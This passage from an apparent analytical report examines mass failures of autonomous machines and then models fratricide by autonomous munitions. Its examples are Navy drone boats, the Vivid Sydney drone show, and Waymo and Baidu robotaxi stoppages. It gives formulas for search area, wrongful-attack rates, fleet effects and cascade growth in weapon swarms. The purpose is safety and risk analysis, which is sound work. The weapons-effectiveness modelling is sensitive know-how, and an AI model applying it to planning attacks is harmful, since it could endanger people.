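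Four sailors wrote unusually blunt comments in a routine follow-up report. They accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that such setbacks were a tiny fraction of its thousands of tests, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It also argued that large exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for problems to surface. That is a fair point about one exercise, but it also means that the fault had passed any earlier checks and then surfaced in more than a dozen boats at once.

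In August 2025, Reuters reported a smaller accident during another Navy test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats were built by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Only two boats collided, so this was not a mass failure. It would be closer to a small cascade if the second boat hit the first because it could not cope with a stationary vessel in its path, but Reuters does not establish that.

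### A drone show in Sydney

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a light show of about 1,000 at Vivid Sydney, an annual festival. DroneXL (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour at Cockle Bay and six landed on the boardwalk. Nobody was hurt. The organisers blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off, according to GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*. Skymagic, the British company that ran the show, told LBC (2026) that some drones had begun an automatic safety landing because they could no longer determine their positions accurately enough.

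Many of the drones flew out of formation before going down, as Mejias and Roberts (2026) describe in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*. One disturbance had briefly sent many working aircraft to the wrong places. An attack drone with the same problem and no safety landing might go on to search the wrong area.

Only about 9% of the fleet fell, although the drones were flying close together in the same show. If a shared cause had disabled every unit, as in the beta-factor example, all 1,000 would have fallen into the water. Reception presumably varied from drone to drone, so most stayed within their safety limits. It would probably vary more among weapons spread over a wide front.

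The head of another drone-show company told GB News that the drones in the water would never fly again and may have cost $1,500 to $2,400 each. According to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, the festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau opened an investigation.

### Driverless taxis that waited for help

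The best-documented case of a fleet stopping together happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the city's largest fleet of driverless taxis, later had to answer questions from the state regulator, and its filing (Waymo, 2026) gives unusually exact figures.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If the software is unsure whether it can proceed, the car asks a remote worker to confirm and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, the remote workers fell behind, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about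 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area affected by San Francisco's power outage, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. City officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, which is consistent with the remaining 4%. At a hearing in March 2026, the officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos, as Frances Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

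Most of the cars' driving software seems to have worked as its designers intended, but the cars all shared the same remote workers, who ran short of time. A team that can easily answer scattered requests from hundreds of cars may be far too small when one event causes many of the cars to request help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said afterwards that the government should require backup remote operations for such emergencies (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

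Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars need human help. A sudden rise in requests now sets off an internal alert, and Waymo can notify the whole fleet of a blackout so that cars cross dark intersections without requesting human confirmation. Skipping that request should prevent many stoppages, but it also removes a human check when many cars face the same problem. If the software misjudged some type of dark intersection, more cars would drive into it. A military that wants its weapons to keep working through jamming faces a similar trade-off.

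The fix was specific to blackouts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after a storm flooded streets and several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

In the Chinese city of Wuhan, the shared cause was probably technical. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on the city's roads. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Baidu operates hundreds of taxis there, so the failure affected a substantial part of the fleet but perhaps not all of it. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides,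 and some passengers were afraid to get out.

Zhen Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger's usual 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. An automated message in the car eventually mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The cause was still under investigation in the days after the stoppage. Baidu suspended the service across the city and restarted it gradually, according to TechNode (2026).

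If Zhu is right, the cars stopped because their designers had decided that a car without a connection should not keep driving. Stopping is sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but it created a new danger when a hundred cars did it on busy roads, and videos appeared to show other drivers rear-ending some of them. Analysts cited by TechNode suspected that the safety stop was not designed for a failure on this scale.

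### Machines that kept going and did the wrong thing

The clearest military example of misdirection in this group involves a single boat. In June 2025, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour for a Navy test, and the crews believed the drones' autonomy software was off. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes what happened when the software on one drone boat came on.

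That software, made by L3Harris, had a rule to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but a tow line held the drone boat much closer than that to another vessel. The drone lurched forward and sped off with the line still attached, then swung back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain, who could not take control of the drone, fell into the water. The drone then turned and sped towards the capsized vessel, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third crew pulled the man from the water. The incident lasted about three minutes, and he had no serious injuries.

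Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the drone a message that released the lock on its autonomy mode. At least at first, the engine worked and the software seems to have followed its rule, but the result was dangerous because the rule made no sense for a boat under tow. A shared rule of this kind could misdirect many boats if they all received the same mistaken message, but here only one did. The boats' makers have since added a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of each boat's mode.

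In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. This problem, which was unrelated to blackouts, is the closest civilian case to a shared targeting fault. The cars were driving normally, without breaking down or asking for help, but they responded wrongly to a particular kind of vehicle, much as the hypothetical munitions respond wrongly to friendly vehicles with cage armour.

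The important difference is timing. Each taxi made the mistake when it happened to meet a stopped school bus, so the company could correct the software between errors. The munitions would meet the new armour in large numbers on the same day.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are closer to fratricide than any of these cases, since working weapons destroyed friendly aircraft, but they happened in separate engagements and did not involve a whole fleet failing at once. The table compares the other cases on the three features that mass fratricide would combine.

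| Case | Many machines affected | Close together in time | Machines kept acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 fighters, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idle drone boats, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Towed drone boat, June 2025 | No | No | Yes, for minutes |
| School-bus fault, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wuhan taxis, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sydney drone show, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Briefly |

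The Sydney show comes closest to having all three, but those drones were unarmed and were not choosing targets.

### How likely a misdirected fleet is

Many of the machines in the table stopped because engineers had programmed them to stop when something seemed wrong, so the table does not show that fleets nearly always stop when they fail together. The boats rejected an input, the show drones lost accuracy in their positions, and the taxis in San Francisco waited for an answer. In each case the machine could detect the problem. If a network confidently classifies a friendly vehicle as hostile, the rest of the weapon gets no sign of a problem, so this kind of safeguard would not activate.

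Stoppages are also easier to notice. A taxi that blocks a junction will be on social media within minutes, but most people who see one pass a school bus won't notice anything unusual. Military failures of either kind may stay hidden for longer. The idle boats of May 2025 became public only in November, after the Journal saw the sailors' report. Military machines could have been misdirected without anyone outside the armed forces knowing, though an incident with many deaths would be hard to hide.

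The absence of any known mass fratricide is weak evidence too, because there have been few opportunities for it. According to Manson, the people running Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the towed boat, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine involved only small groups of drones. If armies had flown 30 missions with large autonomous fleets, each with a one in ten chance of mass fratricide, there would still be about a 4% chance that none ended in it (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). Thirty missions without mass fratricide would therefore rule out only very high rates, and there is no public record of even that many.

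The cases are decent evidence that joint failures happen in practice, and that ordinary events such as a power cut or a line on the map can trigger them. They also suggest that a shared cause often affects only part of a fleet, from about 9% of the drones in Sydney to perhaps 40% of the Navy's boats. Even 9% of a fleet of 1,000 armed drones would be 90 weapons. These percentages come from incidents that became news, so they cannot serve as estimates for the next failure.

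Recovery was slow compared with the time an attack takes. Lockheed Martin needed up to two days to patch the F-22s, and the Navy needed a night to collect its boats. Waymo was faster, suspending its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests began, but its staff were already watching the cars and had working links to them. An army with no radio link to its munitions could only have stopped launching more of them in that time.

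## How much harm failing weapons do over a wide area

Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service in San Francisco, and the main result was blocked traffic. An armed fleet could do far more harm in that time. A weapon's damage potential, according to Scharre, depends on:

- the weapon's armament and the kind of target it attacks (a 2,000-pound bomb does more damage than a taser, and a weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that hunts radars);
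- the time between the failure and its correction;
- the speed at which the weapon attacks one target after another;
- the amount of ammunition it carries;
- the distance it can cover.

By these measures, an intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets. Aggregate damage potential is the total for all weapons of one type operating at the same time. A fleet would come close to that total only if most of its weapons failed together, which shared software makes possible. Damage potential does not measure how likely a failure is. Scharre points out that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control and still cause a catastrophe when it did fail.

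### Four weapons with the same fault

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. All four have the same seeker and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition, are real. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry missiles and fly home afterwards. Only one of the drones needs an operator's permission before each attack.

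A HARM with this fault poses limited danger because its short flight and narrow field of view make it unlikely to find a wrong object. The crew decides on each launch, so they can stop firing after one missile hits the wrong object.

The Harpy is much more likely to come across something it misidentifies because it searches for a long time. Its crew can stop launching too, but they may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. Each Harpy can still make only one mistaken attack, because the attack destroys it.

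The drone that needs an operator's approval to fire can search as widely as the Harpy. When its software detects what it classes as an enemy radar, the drone sends the data, and perhaps a picture, to the operator and waits. If the software starts classing friendly radars as enemy ones, the operator can refuse to attack them. If the operator approves one by mistake, the drone fires a single missile, and the operator can stop the rest. This protection depends on how well the operator checks each target.

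The drone that attacks without human approval has the highest damage potential of the four. It could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre estimated in 2016 that such a drone might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles.

The Harpy's long flight time makes one wrongful attack more likely, while a large magazine of missiles allows several on one flight. A crew launching a HARM can consider whether a particular radar is in a town, but a crew launching a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable in general.

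### Estimating wrongful attacks

Scharre gives no formula for any of this. US Air Force researchers had worked out suitable ones a decade earlier, when the Pentagon was developing munitions that search a wide area for vehicles. They wanted to know how often such a munition would hit its target, and for that they had to estimate how often it would waste itself on something else. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calls anything that could fool the recognition software a false target, for example a vehicle of similar size and shape. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, add the area a munition covers. Together the two papers give:

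- area searched = sensor width × speed × time;
- false target attack rate = false targets per square kilometre × chance of misidentifying each one;
- chance of at least one wrongful attack = 1 − e^(−rate × area searched), where e is about 2.718.

The last formula assumes that the false targets lie scattered at random and that nothing else ends the search.

Suppose a single-use drone has a sensor that covers a strip 1 km wide and flies at 100 km/h for an hour, searching 100 square kilometres. If there are 0.05 friendly vehicles per square kilometre, it will encounter five of them on average. If its software misidentifies 1% of friendly vehicles, about 5% of such flights will end in a wrongful attack. If the vehicles have the new cage armour and the software misidentifies 90% of them, about 99% of flights will.

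The fault makes each misidentification 90 times as likely but a wrongful attack only about 20 times as likely, because a single-use drone can attack only once. A drone that could keep attacking would make an average of 4.5 wrongful attacks per flight.

Flight time has a large effect even without the fault. If the same drone flew for only four and a half minutes, like a HARM, its chance of a wrongful attack would be about 0.4%. If it flew for two and a half hours, like a Harpy, the chance would be about 12%. (The real weapons also differ in speed and in how much their seekers cover.)

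The density of false targets depends on both the place and the weapon. Jacques notes that a munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert will attack far fewer wrong objects than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. Weapons that hunt people are especially dangerous because they encounter so many false targets. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers typically train self-targeting drones on broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". If the drone in the example hunted people and there were ten friendly soldiers or civilians per square kilometre, it would encounter 1,000 in an hour. Even if it misidentified one in 1,000, it would make at least one wrongful attack on about 63% of its flights.

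A low error rate per encounter can therefore make a weapon seem much safer than it is. Scharre imagines officials who approve a weapon after learning that it has a one in 10,000 chance of fratricide. But the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had put the number of possible interactions between the Patriot and friendly forces in the millions. If the one in 10,000 chance applied to each interaction, a major campaign could produce hundreds of fratricides.

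### Making the software more cautious

An army can reduce wrongful attacks by letting a munition attack only when it finds a very close match with a target, but the munition will then miss more real targets. Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a munition searching for one target among many false ones. At the setting most likely to attack the real target, the munition attacked it 53.5% of the time and a false target 31.8% of the time. A stricter setting that limited wrongful attacks to 20% reduced attacks on the real target to 48.3%.

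That seems a good trade-off, but 20% is still a high rate for a weapon that operates near its own side. *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) describes a commander who wants more than a 50% chance of attacking the target and less than a 30% chance of attacking anything else. No setting achieved both, even with five warheads. Kish also warned that autonomy by definition removes the human check, and imagined the headlines after such a weapon destroyed a school bus.

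These calculations use the sensor's expected performance. If a latent fault raises the misidentification rate from 1% to 90%, the planners will have chosen their setting based on the wrong rate.

Jacques considered a different safeguard, in which one munition attacks only if a second one agrees. If their errors are independent, the chance that both misidentify a vehicle is the square of the chance that one does. An error rate of 1% falls to 0.01%, but a rate of 90% falls only to 81%. If both munitions have the same fault and look at the same cage armour, their errors may not be independent, and the reduction could be even smaller. The safeguard is therefore more effective against occasional errors than against the frequent or shared errors that could cause mass fratricide.

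### How the example compares with real weapons

The figure of 100 square kilometres is close to what American engineers planned for LOCAAS, a small munition from the 1990s that would have searched for vehicles by itself. The Air Force later cancelled it. A programme slide on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website lists a goal of 50 square kilometres per munition and 16 munitions per fighter aircraft. According to another FAS page, a powered version was to fly for up to 30 minutes and search 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres.

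Under the example's assumptions about friendly vehicles and a 90% fault, one fighter's load of 16 munitions would make about 14 wrongful attacks if each munition met the goal of searching 50 square kilometres. The programme based its cost target on buying 12,000 munitions. Together they could have searched 600,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Ukraine, though no air force would have had them all in flight at once.

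Small drones have so far searched much less in public tests. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a 2026 demonstration in Sweden in which a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors looked for targets for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and attacked it. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no communications link. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn for it, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

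In a separate test that Tom's Hardware describes, a drone with similar software flew at around 20 metres per second. At that speed, it would cover 4 km in a 200-second search. Even if it searched a strip 1 km wide, which is probably generous for a small camera, it would encounter only 0.2 friendly vehicles on average at the density in the example. The 90% fault would then lead to a wrongful attack in about 16% of flights. The risk is this low largely because the search is short, and a military that bought such drones would presumably want longer searches.

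### From one drone to a thousand

For 1,000 drones, the example gives about 49 wrongful attacks without the fault and 989 with it. The second figure is too high for most situations, mainly because it ignores overlap between the drones' search areas. Each drone searches 100 square kilometres, so the fleet's searches add up to 100,000 square kilometres. If the drones are all searching the same strip, 500 km long and 20 km deep, they cover only 10,000 square kilometres. That strip contains only 500 friendly vehicles, and ten drones on average would pass over each of them.

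To correct for this, assume that all the drones search at random for an hour and that every wrongful attack destroys a vehicle. Each attack removes one drone and one vehicle, so there are always 500 more drones than vehicles. The ratio of vehicles to drones starts at 0.5 and falls to:

0.5 × e^(−5p)

Here p is the chance of misidentifying a vehicle, and the 5 is the 500 surplus drones multiplied by the 1% of the area that each can search in an hour. If p is 0.01, the drones destroy about 47 vehicles, hardly fewer than before. If p is 0.9, they destroy about 497, leaving about three.

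The harm also comes early. If all 1,000 drones are over the area when the fault takes effect, they make about 67 wrongful attacks in the first minute and destroy half of the friendly vehicles in about five and a half minutes. A single drone with the same fault would take more than 13 minutes on average to find its first wrong target. A large fleet can therefore do most of its damage before an operator watching a single drone would have seen it go wrong.

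Military vehicles often travel in columns rather than being scattered at random. If the friendly vehicles travel in groups of ten, most drones will not encounter any, and those that do can attack only once. There may also be enemy vehicles in the area, and a drone that attacks one is no longer a danger to anyone else. Jacques gives an example with 0.1 enemy vehicles per square kilometre, of which the munition recognises 80%. The table corrects separately for grouping and for enemy vehicles, using the fleet of 1,000.

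| Change to the example | Wrongful attacks if drones misidentify 1% | Wrongful attacks if drones misidentify 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 989 |
| Only 500 friendly vehicles in the area | 47 | 497 |
| Friendly vehicles in groups of ten | 47 | 393 |
| Enemy vehicles in the same area | 6 | 360 |

With any one of these corrections, the fault still leads to hundreds of wrongful attacks. The last gives the lowest figures, but it would be least reliable when the army needed it most. For example, a navigation error could send the drones behind their own lines, where they would find many friendly vehicles and hardly any enemy ones.

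Wrecks could also change the result, because later drones may attack a burnt-out vehicle again if it still resembles a target. If 989 attacks were spread at random over 500 vehicles, about 431 vehicles would take at least one hit and 69 would escape.

The calculation also treats each encounter as independent, although a drone is more likely to misidentify a vehicle that another drone has already misidentified. Jacques illustrates this with a mixture of three kinds of false target, which a munition misidentifies 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10% across the mixture. But if one munition has already misidentified an object, the object is probably one of the more confusing kinds, and a second munition will misidentify it 14.5% of the time. Jacques recommends that munitions approach from different directions or fly on offset paths, so that they see the same object differently.

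In an extreme case, an error rate of 1% could mean that the software always misidentifies five of the 500 vehicles, perhaps because of unusual equipment on the roof, and never misidentifies the rest. The fleet would then destroy five vehicles instead of 47. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing whether the errors repeatedly affect the same few vehicles, as well as the average error rate. For the cage armour, the harm depends on how many vehicles have it.

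### What single-use weapons limit

A single-use weapon can make at most one wrongful attack, so 1,000 of them can make at most 1,000, whatever their software does. A drone carrying several missiles can make more than one, so in Scharre's comparison, a drone that attacks without human approval is more dangerous than the single-use Harpy.

But armies buy single-use drones in much larger numbers, which cancels much of the advantage. A fleet of 250 reusable drones carrying four missiles each has as many warheads as the 1,000 single-use drones. With the 90% fault and an hour's search, each reusable drone would make about 3.4 wrongful attacks on average, or around 850 in total. The single-use fleet would make 989 by the same simple calculation. For one hour, at least, the total number of warheads matters more than how many each drone carries. The reusable drones would be more dangerous if they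 flew for longer, or if they returned to base, rearmed and took off again before anyone found the fault.

Extra warheads also make no difference once a drone has more than it has wrong targets to use them on. In Kish's example of the commander, a vehicle with five warheads performed about as well as one with an unlimited supply.

One attack can also kill several people, as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

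The limit does not apply to an aircraft that finds targets for other weapons. Kish treats such a scout as having infinitely many warheads, because its mission continues after each attack. A scout with a recognition fault could keep sending wrong targets to single-use munitions as long as anyone had munitions to launch.

### What brings the attacks to an end

Failing weapons can stop because they run out of ammunition or fuel, a timer expires, an operator recalls them, or someone destroys them.

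A failing weapon can keep doing harm until it runs out of fuel, which takes minutes for a HARM and perhaps a day for Scharre's large drone. A timer can stop it sooner, and militaries may restrict a weapon's time and area of operation for this reason. How much a timer helps depends on how fast the harm accumulates. In the example with 500 friendly vehicles, stopping every drone after 30 minutes would cut the losses from 47 to 24 if the drones misidentified 1% of vehicles. If they misidentified 90%, it would save only about 25 of the 497 vehicles otherwise lost, because the drones would already have destroyed the rest.

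Engineers can design weapons to be recalled after release. *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) reports a demonstration in which operators redirected a search munition after its release, over a commercial satellite link. The link also let one operator monitor and control several munitions. However, adding a link to every cheap drone costs money and gives an enemy something to jam or locate. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no such link.

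When jamming cuts a weapon's link to its operators, what the weapon does next depends on how its designers prepared for the loss. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A fail-deadly weapon keeps choosing targets, and its operators can only wait for it to run out of fuel or ammunition.

An army that has no link to its drones can still stop launching more, which helps a great deal if it sends them out gradually. Suppose it plans to launch 200 of the faulty drones per hour for five hours, but someone orders a halt after 30 minutes. By then 100 drones have taken off. About 60 of them have already made wrongful attacks, and most of the 40 still in the air will do so too. The order doesn't stop those 40, but it keeps the other 900 on the ground. If the army had launched all 1,000 at once, the order would have come too late to make any difference.

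The total damage that failing weapons can do depends more on how many are operating at once than on how many the army owns. A force with 10,000 drones that never has more than 50 in the air risks about 50 wrongful attacks after it stops launching. The drawback of keeping that number low is that the army gives up large simultaneous attacks, which are attractive because they overwhelm an enemy's defences.

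The army could also shoot its own drones down. Ukrainian air defence units have intercepted at least one Russian drone with an onboard targeting computer, according to International Business Times. But air defence crews normally try to avoid hitting friendly aircraft, and they would first have to learn that their own drones had become dangerous. They would probably save few vehicles from 1,000 drones that do half their damage in less than six minutes. They would have more success against a large drone that stays up all day.

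### Harm without firing

A failing weapon can disrupt an army even if it never attacks anything. Scharre credits Borrie with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer responds to commands. If an armed drone ignores orders and keeps circling over a road, nobody on the ground can be sure it won't attack them. Commanders may have to close the road, as if it were mined. Scharre calls this "accidental mining" and notes that it could affect a much wider area than ordinary mines. Borrie's paper for UNIDIR also mentions weapons that keep everyone out of an area, "friendlies as well as hostiles".

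The commander on the ground doesn't know how many vehicles the drones would misidentify, so the disruption doesn't depend on that number. If a battalion loses one truck to a drone from its own side, it may keep all its vehicles under cover until the other drones run out of fuel. That would take an hour for the drones in the example, two and a half hours for Harpies, and up to a day for Scharre's large drone. Supplies and ambulances would have to wait. Unlike mines, the drones would eventually stop being a danger without anyone clearing them, but to tell when it was safe to move, the battalion would need to know how many were still in the air and when they had taken off.

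## How a failure spreads from one machine to another

In a cascading failure, one machine's error causes the next, so a fault in a single drone could start one. By contrast, a fault that each drone acts on separately has to be in every drone to do great harm.

A cascade does more harm before anyone stops it if the machines are tightly coupled. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom UNIDIR quotes, called two things tightly coupled if there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them. One part's failure then reaches the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, according to Scharre, the first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve in the emergency cooling system, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve that had stuck open. Weapons are tightly coupled if one acts on another's data, or reacts to another's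 fire, without waiting for a person.

### A false target report on a shared link

Drones that share target reports can help each other, for example when one that is low on fuel leaves a target to a neighbour, but they can also spread errors. Suppose a drone classes a friendly truck as hostile and sends the truck's position to the rest of its group, and five nearby drones turn towards it. If their software lets them attack based on the report alone, one error leads to several attacks on the truck and the vehicles around it. If each drone has to identify a target for itself, the report still brings five more drones to a friendly column, where each may make its own mistake.

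A subtler problem arises when the software treats another drone's report as extra evidence. Suppose friendly and hostile vehicles are equally common, and a drone attacks only if its software calculates at least a 95% chance that a vehicle is hostile. The first drone's camera image of the truck is five times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a friendly one. On that image alone, the chance that the truck is hostile is 5/6, or about 83%, so the drone reports a possible target but doesn't attack. A second drone gets a similar image and counts the report as separate evidence of the same strength. This raises the odds to 25 to 1, or a chance of about 96%, so the second drone attacks.

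Neither drone would have attacked alone. The mistake is counting one drone's report as independent evidence when both run the same software. The same thing can happen if another drone repeats a report without identifying the source, since the drone that first sent it may take the repetition as confirmation. The reported vehicle may not exist, just as a false missile track preceded the second Patriot shootdown of 2003.

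### A swarm with a faulty member

A swarm is a group of machines that divide work by exchanging messages. Military swarms are still small. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes eight weeks of army experiments in 2026 with a swarm of eight drones intended for tasks such as reconnaissance.

In an armed swarm, a drone with a navigation fault might find an enemy convoy but report its position three kilometres off, at the location of a friendly convoy. The swarm's software then sends six drones from their own search areas to the friendly convoy, and the remaining drones spread out to fill the gaps. One wrong position has changed the task of every drone in the group, even though the others all work properly.

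Engineers have often tested swarms by making robots drop out. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), swarms reorganised themselves after up to two-thirds of their robots had failed permanently. The swarm in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) redistributed search, relay and response roles when some of its robots failed. But the failed robots in that experiment stopped taking part, so it didn't test what happens when a robot stays in the group and misleads the others.

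A partly failed robot can disrupt a swarm more than one that has failed completely. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) analysed how six kinds of fault in a swarm of wirelessly connected robots would affect five group behaviours, such as moving together towards a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. Total failure of a robot was the least serious fault, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went around it. In the serious cases, a robot could no longer move but its radio still worked. The others kept trying to stay in contact with it, which held the whole swarm back.

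Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how failed robots affect the rest of a swarm, using ten small wheeled robots that stayed together by infrared signals. They disabled one or two robots and timed how long the others took to get away from them, over ten runs of each kind.

| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
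| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but live signals | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors but live signals | 1,279 seconds |

When two robots partly failed, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated how reliability changes with size. They assumed that a robot fails on average once in eight hours, always in the harmful way, and that the swarm can cope as long as 90% of its robots work. A larger swarm has more failures and also takes longer to escape each one. By their estimate, a swarm of 40 robots would have only a 50% chance of working. They admitted that their evidence came from swarms of ten, and the exact figure depends on this way of moving. They concluded more broadly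 that large swarms need something like an immune response to find and isolate faulty members.

These robots did not send false target reports, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about weapons. It does support the idea that a faulty machine is most harmful while the others still respond to it. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) offers a test for this that compares a swarm containing faulty robots with a smaller swarm without them. An army could make the same comparison for a drone with a navigation fault. If the swarm would do better without it, the drone should leave the network as soon as its software detects the fault.

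Winfield and Nembrini also described swarms as having no common-mode failure point, since no central part controls the rest. This is true of the random hardware faults they studied, which affected fewer than 5% of the robots, but a mistake in the software that all the robots share would be a common-mode failure point.

### Friendly units that fire back

A wrongful attack can also spread through the reactions of its victims. Suppose a reusable drone fires at a friendly column. The column's air defence crew shoots back and reports that drones of this type are hostile. Neighbouring units start firing at every such drone, including those that work correctly. If the drones' software allows them to attack whatever fires on them, they fire back, and the losses convince the neighbouring units that the report was right.

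Part of this sequence occurred in Iraq in 2003. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot reacted to the radar signal by firing at the radar and destroying it before the battery had launched anything. Nobody was killed. The decision to fire was the pilot's, so people can also pass on a machine's error. The exchange went no further, and Scharre credits the Patriot crews, who quickly regained control of their weapons, with keeping the Patriot's errors from growing into mass fratricide. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

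Return fire can also stop a cascade, because a drone that the column shoots down can't attack anyone else. A single-use munition is destroyed in its own attack, so the main risk is that friendly units will then fire at other drones or at the vehicles that launch them.

### How long a chain of attacks lasts

A simple model of how epidemics spread can describe all these cases. Let R be the average number of further wrongful attacks that each wrongful attack directly causes. One initial attack causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below one, the expected total, including the first attack, is:

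1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Suppose each failure causes an average of R further failures. Counting the first, the average total is 2 failures if R is 0.5, and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above one, the chain can grow until weapons or targets run out.

Chains vary widely around these averages. If R is 0.9 and the number of further attacks each attack causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of initial attacks cause no others, while about 4% lead to chains of 50 or more. Even with an R of 1.5, about 42% of chains die out on their own. An army that has seen a few isolated mistakes therefore can't conclude that R is low.

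For a false target report, R is the number of drones that receive it, multiplied by the share that respond and by the chance that a responding drone attacks wrongly. If a report reaches 20 drones, a quarter of them respond and each responder has a 10% chance of attacking wrongly, R is 20 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the army connects more drones so that the report reaches 40, R rises to 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite total.

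R would be higher on crowded battlefields, and higher if drones were allowed to attack on another drone's report or return fire automatically. An army could lower it by limiting how many drones may respond to one report, deleting reports after a few minutes, or requiring each drone to confirm the target with a different kind of sensor. R would also fall during a cascade as munitions and vehicles run out.

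A cascade also multiplies the harm from a shared fault, which can start many chains at once. The fleet of 1,000 drones in the earlier example made about 47 wrongful attacks when its software misidentified 1% of the 500 friendly vehicles. With an R of 0.5, the total would be roughly 94.

How much people can do depends on how fast the failure spreads, which R doesn't measure. Suppose R is 2 and each step takes one minute. If there are enough weapons and targets, there have been 63 attacks after five minutes and 2,047 after ten. If each step instead takes an hour because a person has to approve the next attack, only the first attack has happened after ten minutes. Requiring approval might also lower R, but even if it doesn't, it gives people time to find out what went wrong.

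There appears to be no public estimate of R for any weapon.

### The flash crash of 2010

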